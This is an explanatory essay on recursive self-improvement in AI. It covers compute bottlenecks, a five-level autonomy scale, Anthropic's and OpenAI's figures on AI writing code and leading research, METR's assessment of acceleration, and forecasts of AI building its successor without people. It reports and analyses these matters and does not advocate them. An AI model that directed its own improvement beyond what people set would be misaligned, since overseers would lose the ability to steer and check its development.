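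Computing power could also be a much stricter limit than in this model. Suppose that research output is 2/(1/L + 1/C), where L is labour and C is computing power. If both equal 1, output is 1, and increasing labour alone can never raise it above 2. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the *elasticity of substitution*, which is one half in this example. Whenever it is below 1, the scarce input sets a ceiling on output, whereas above 1, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other.

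Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their basic model gave about 2.6, which suggests that labour can easily replace computing power. A second model, which accounted for the rising cost of experiments on the largest AI models, gave about zero. That suggests labour can hardly replace computing power at all. With only four companies and a decade of data, they could not determine which model was right.

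Kaplan's article gives some support to both sides. He writes that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in ability, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than outsiders had estimated. IT之家 reports that his colleague Sam McCandlish thinks progress may keep accelerating as AI takes over more research on algorithms, even without much larger training runs. But Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. These statements are compatible, because a company may use far more computing power on experiments than on training the final model they lead to. The size of a single training run is therefore not a measure of how much computing power the loop would need.

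The same issue affects attempts to measure how much AI already contributes. According to Tadepalli, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes about 80% of the company's recent acceleration to AI. His own calculation, which allows for extra computing power, puts AI's share below half.

### Hardware and real-world tests

Peter Bentley objects that a system cannot improve itself recursively unless it can improve its training and hardware and test the results exhaustively in the real world. The Chinese researchers whose paper prompted his comments in Live Science accept part of this. They expect self-improving systems to need enormous computing power and human supervision, and note that self-improvement is pointless if building and testing a successor costs more than the successor is worth.

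Recursive self-improvement does not strictly require better hardware. AlphaEvolve shortened the training of Google's models on existing chips, and if *r* is high enough, software improvements can accelerate even if the hardware stays the same. Yampolskiy argues that better hardware mostly makes a system faster, and that a system needs new algorithms to get better at improving itself. A computer's maximum speed and memory do set a final limit, but Bentley would have to show that this limit is close.

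People can also supply whatever the AI systems cannot. Yampolskiy calls this *indirect* recursive improvement, and it already happens when engineers use AI tools to build new models. But the human work then limits the overall speed. If people still do a tenth of the work at their old pace, the whole process can be at most ten times as fast as before, however quickly machines do the rest. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at the University of Oxford, told Live Science that she expects a gradual handover, in which there may never be an obvious last model built by people.

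The point about testing is stronger, although "exhaustively" is too strong a requirement. Neither aeroplanes nor organisms were tested in every possible condition. But tests that take a fixed amount of time would change the growth condition. Suppose that *r* is 1.2, the first doubling takes 12 months of research, and each doubling also needs a month of trials that cannot be shortened. Ten doublings then take 85 months, compared with 75 without the trials, so the early effect is small. Later, the research time shrinks towards zero while the month of trials remains, so quality can double at most once a month. That is still very fast, but quality would no longer grow without limit in a finite time.

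Trials take longer for some tasks than for others. A computer can check a proof or time a program almost immediately, but a new drug has to be tested on patients and a bridge under loads. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar point in a 2024 essay, writing that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust" (TechRadar, *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*). A self-improving system could therefore advance quickly in mathematics and programming while its progress in medicine or engineering depended on the speed of experiments.

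## How much of the work of building successors AI does in late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI, the makers of the Claude and GPT models, use their current models to help build the next ones. Both have published figures on this work, and an outside organisation has examined Anthropic's. The figures cover amounts of code, completed tasks and the speed of progress, but none of them measures how close a model is to building its successor alone.

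### Five levels of self-improvement

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, some AI companies use "recursive self-improvement" for any contribution AI makes to improving a model, while others use it only for improvement that AI carries out entirely by itself.

In September 2026 Duan, Liu, Tang and colleagues, from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other institutions, proposed a scale of five levels in *The Last AI Built by Humans*. This outline combines the accounts in CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* and by Bai, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Compile Once, Run Cheap*:

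| Level | What the AI system does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out improvement procedures that people designed |
| 2 | Also chooses how to improve itself |
| 3 and 4 | Also decides what new information or experience it needs, and adapts after deployment |
| 5 | Also keeps improving the methods of improvement |

An improvement counts only if it lasts beyond the task that prompted it and passes to later systems, so a chatbot that corrects one answer is not on the scale. The levels rank systems by the decisions they make, not by how much they improve. A level 1 system with a good human procedure could improve more than a level 5 system, which might make no progress.

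A system below level 5 could build one successor without people by designing and training the new model with existing methods. Level 5 matters for a long line of successors, which would eventually exhaust those methods. In both cases, the system could still rely on chips and power stations that people built. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore asks that any claim of autonomy specify where people are involved and how much.

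The leading companies mostly work at levels 1 and 2. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can find its own method for an engineering problem when people supply the goal, but is much weaker at choosing goals. In its most autonomous published example, from April 2026, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% matched the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100% matched a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

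Bai and colleagues place their system at the first three levels, for a narrow purpose. A language model wrote programs for a simulated two-armed robot, ran them, read the records of what went wrong and revised them. Revising the previous version beat writing a new one from scratch in all eight controlled comparisons. When Bai and colleagues corrected for the advantage of picking the best of several attempts, revision won only five of the eight. The model that wrote the programs never changed, so they do not claim level 5. *Hyperagents* came closer to that level, because its agents could edit the procedure that proposed their changes.

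### Anthropic's figures

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few per cent before Anthropic released Claude Code, its programming agent, in February 2025. The 80% figure covers lines that engineers merged into the production code. It may be slightly low, because the count misses some of Claude's lines and the remainder includes code that other software generated automatically. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but their estimates include scripts and experimental code.

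The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it doesn't account for the quality of the code. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate what the increase implies for research. If research output depends on code and other work through a formula like the one Tadepalli used for labour and computing power, with an exponent of one third for code, then eight times as much code only doubles the output, since 8^(1/3) is 2. In all of Kwa's models, a researcher's output more than doubles, but the models assume that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. Some of his colleagues disagree with him.

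In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 people in its research teams about how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, which Anthropic thinks was somewhat too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked the company to say what the question was and how long people had spent answering it. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and how it framed its questions.

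The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. That was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. These estimates came from interviews and informal polls on Slack. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because staff had put little effort into their answers and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

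In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development. By "leading" it meant that Claude can complete most of a given task from a general instruction, under human supervision. This figure is more informative than the share of code because it covers whole tasks. But even if Claude does most of the work, a person may still make the one decision a task depends on.

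### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", defined as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. This figure measures running time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full workday.

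OpenAI also used an AI agent to classify researchers' sessions by whether they succeeded and how long the task would have taken a person. It excluded sessions with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

These success rates cover only the part of OpenAI's research that people chose to hand over to agents. Researchers probably hand over work they expect agents to manage, which raises the rates, but they have also been handing over longer and more complex tasks than before, which lowers them. The rise could therefore overstate or understate how much the agents improved.

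OpenAI's staff say agents are especially good at fixing problems with the systems that run experiments. Several teams held regular sessions to help researchers with such problems. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team has stopped its sessions.

The report also sorts the agents' output into six phases of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agents did more of every kind of work in August than in January, but high-level planning remained a very small fraction of the text they produced. Volume of text is a poor measure of planning, since one page of plans can lead to a great deal of code. But OpenAI also says directly that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

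### METR's assessment of the speed of progress

METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to estimate how fast the company's models were improving, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 staff. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

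The main published evidence is an index that combines scores on many tests. METR estimates that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier estimated 1.7, but METR also included new models that Anthropic had not released.

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the current acceleration. It estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but this figure is very uncertain, and Tadepalli considers it too high. Anthropic told METR that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

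The 26% figure fits that account. Suppose it refers to working time. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would be only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). To double the speed of research by itself, AI would also have to help with much of the other 74%.

According to Infobae, METR gave two reasons why the acceleration may be smaller than it appears. The index covers tasks with easily checked answers, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. METR found no evidence of a major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the work, and it is not confident in this conclusion.

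Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the public report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement for much of the case. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, but the companies it works with give it access to their models.

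Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, concluded from her colleagues' report that the company had apparently crossed it. McCandlish wrote on 5 November that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands against the policy.

### Code, tasks and speed

AI could write 100% of the code without speeding up progress if people still took as long to decide what to build and to check it. Part of this is already happening at Anthropic, where engineers now produce code faster than people can review it. The speed of progress could also double without any help from AI if a company bought enough chips. Task completion is more relevant to whether AI can build its successor, but a model could complete every task it received without being able to choose the next one.

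Whether AI can build a successor alone depends on the work that people still do, which is mainly choosing problems and deciding which results to trust. Anthropic has tested Claude models on a small part of this work. It collected 129 moments from early 2026 when a researcher working with Claude had taken a detour, and showed the models the work up to that point. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better next step. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

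Anthropic had selected moments when the researcher's choice could have been better. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The evaluator was also a Claude model. The models are getting better at avoiding certain human mistakes, but these results do not show that their judgement is better overall.

Repeated self-improvement also requires each generation to be better at improving models than the one before. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics research, recommends testing this by giving the old and new versions of an improvement process the same starting system. Anthropic runs a similar test on a small scale, giving each new Claude the same code for training a small model and asking it to make the code as fast as possible while passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code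 about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

This is direct evidence that later models are better at one part of building a successor. But the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. A full test would have two generations of Claude each build a complete model without help, using the same starting code, data and computing power, and compare the results. No company appears to have published such a test.

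### Forecasts of a fully automated successor

Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, has estimated a 60% chance that an AI system will build its successor without people by the end of 2028. Elon Musk said in March 2026 that his company xAI might fully automate the improvement of its models by the end of the year, and would do so no later than 2027. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, extrapolated Anthropic's figures and found near full automation plausible by the end of 2027. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but people would supervise it, so reaching that goal would not by itself fulfil Clark's forecast.

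*When AI builds itself*, which Clark co-wrote, gives reasons to expect full automation. Major new ideas in AI have arrived years apart, and most progress in between has come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude is already good at this kind of work. The length of the software tasks that models complete half the time has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. Anthropic suggests that models may acquire research judgement, as they have acquired other abilities they once lacked. It also considers that judgement may not improve with more data and computing power, in which case progress would need a new idea.

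John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, is more cautious. In an Associated Press article carried by the Los Angeles Times, he said that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. In his view, attempts to have models train and improve new AI systems have brought minor gains and no great creative leaps. Yang, an expert quoted in Der Spiegel (2026), says a truly self-learning system would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence and would work out the rest. According to Yang, people still decide which part of the code AI should improve, and they have to check the result line by line because it often does not work.

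The objection about unreliable code is weakening. Many Anthropic staff think Claude's code is now about as good as their own, and an automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change. When tested on past changes, this reviewer caught about a third of the bugs behind failures of the company's website. The objection about choosing what to improve remains strong, since both companies confirm that people still set the direction.

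Thickstun and Yang describe what AI does now, so they could be right even if Clark's forecast comes true. They and Clark disagree about whether the remaining human work can be automated by the same methods as the rest. Extrapolating from the research that Claude already leads assumes that it can. But companies probably automate the easiest work first, so the last quarter could take much longer to automate than the first.

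Clark's forecast is also much stricter than a forecast of rapid progress. It would not have come true if people still did 1% of the work, even if research had become many times faster.
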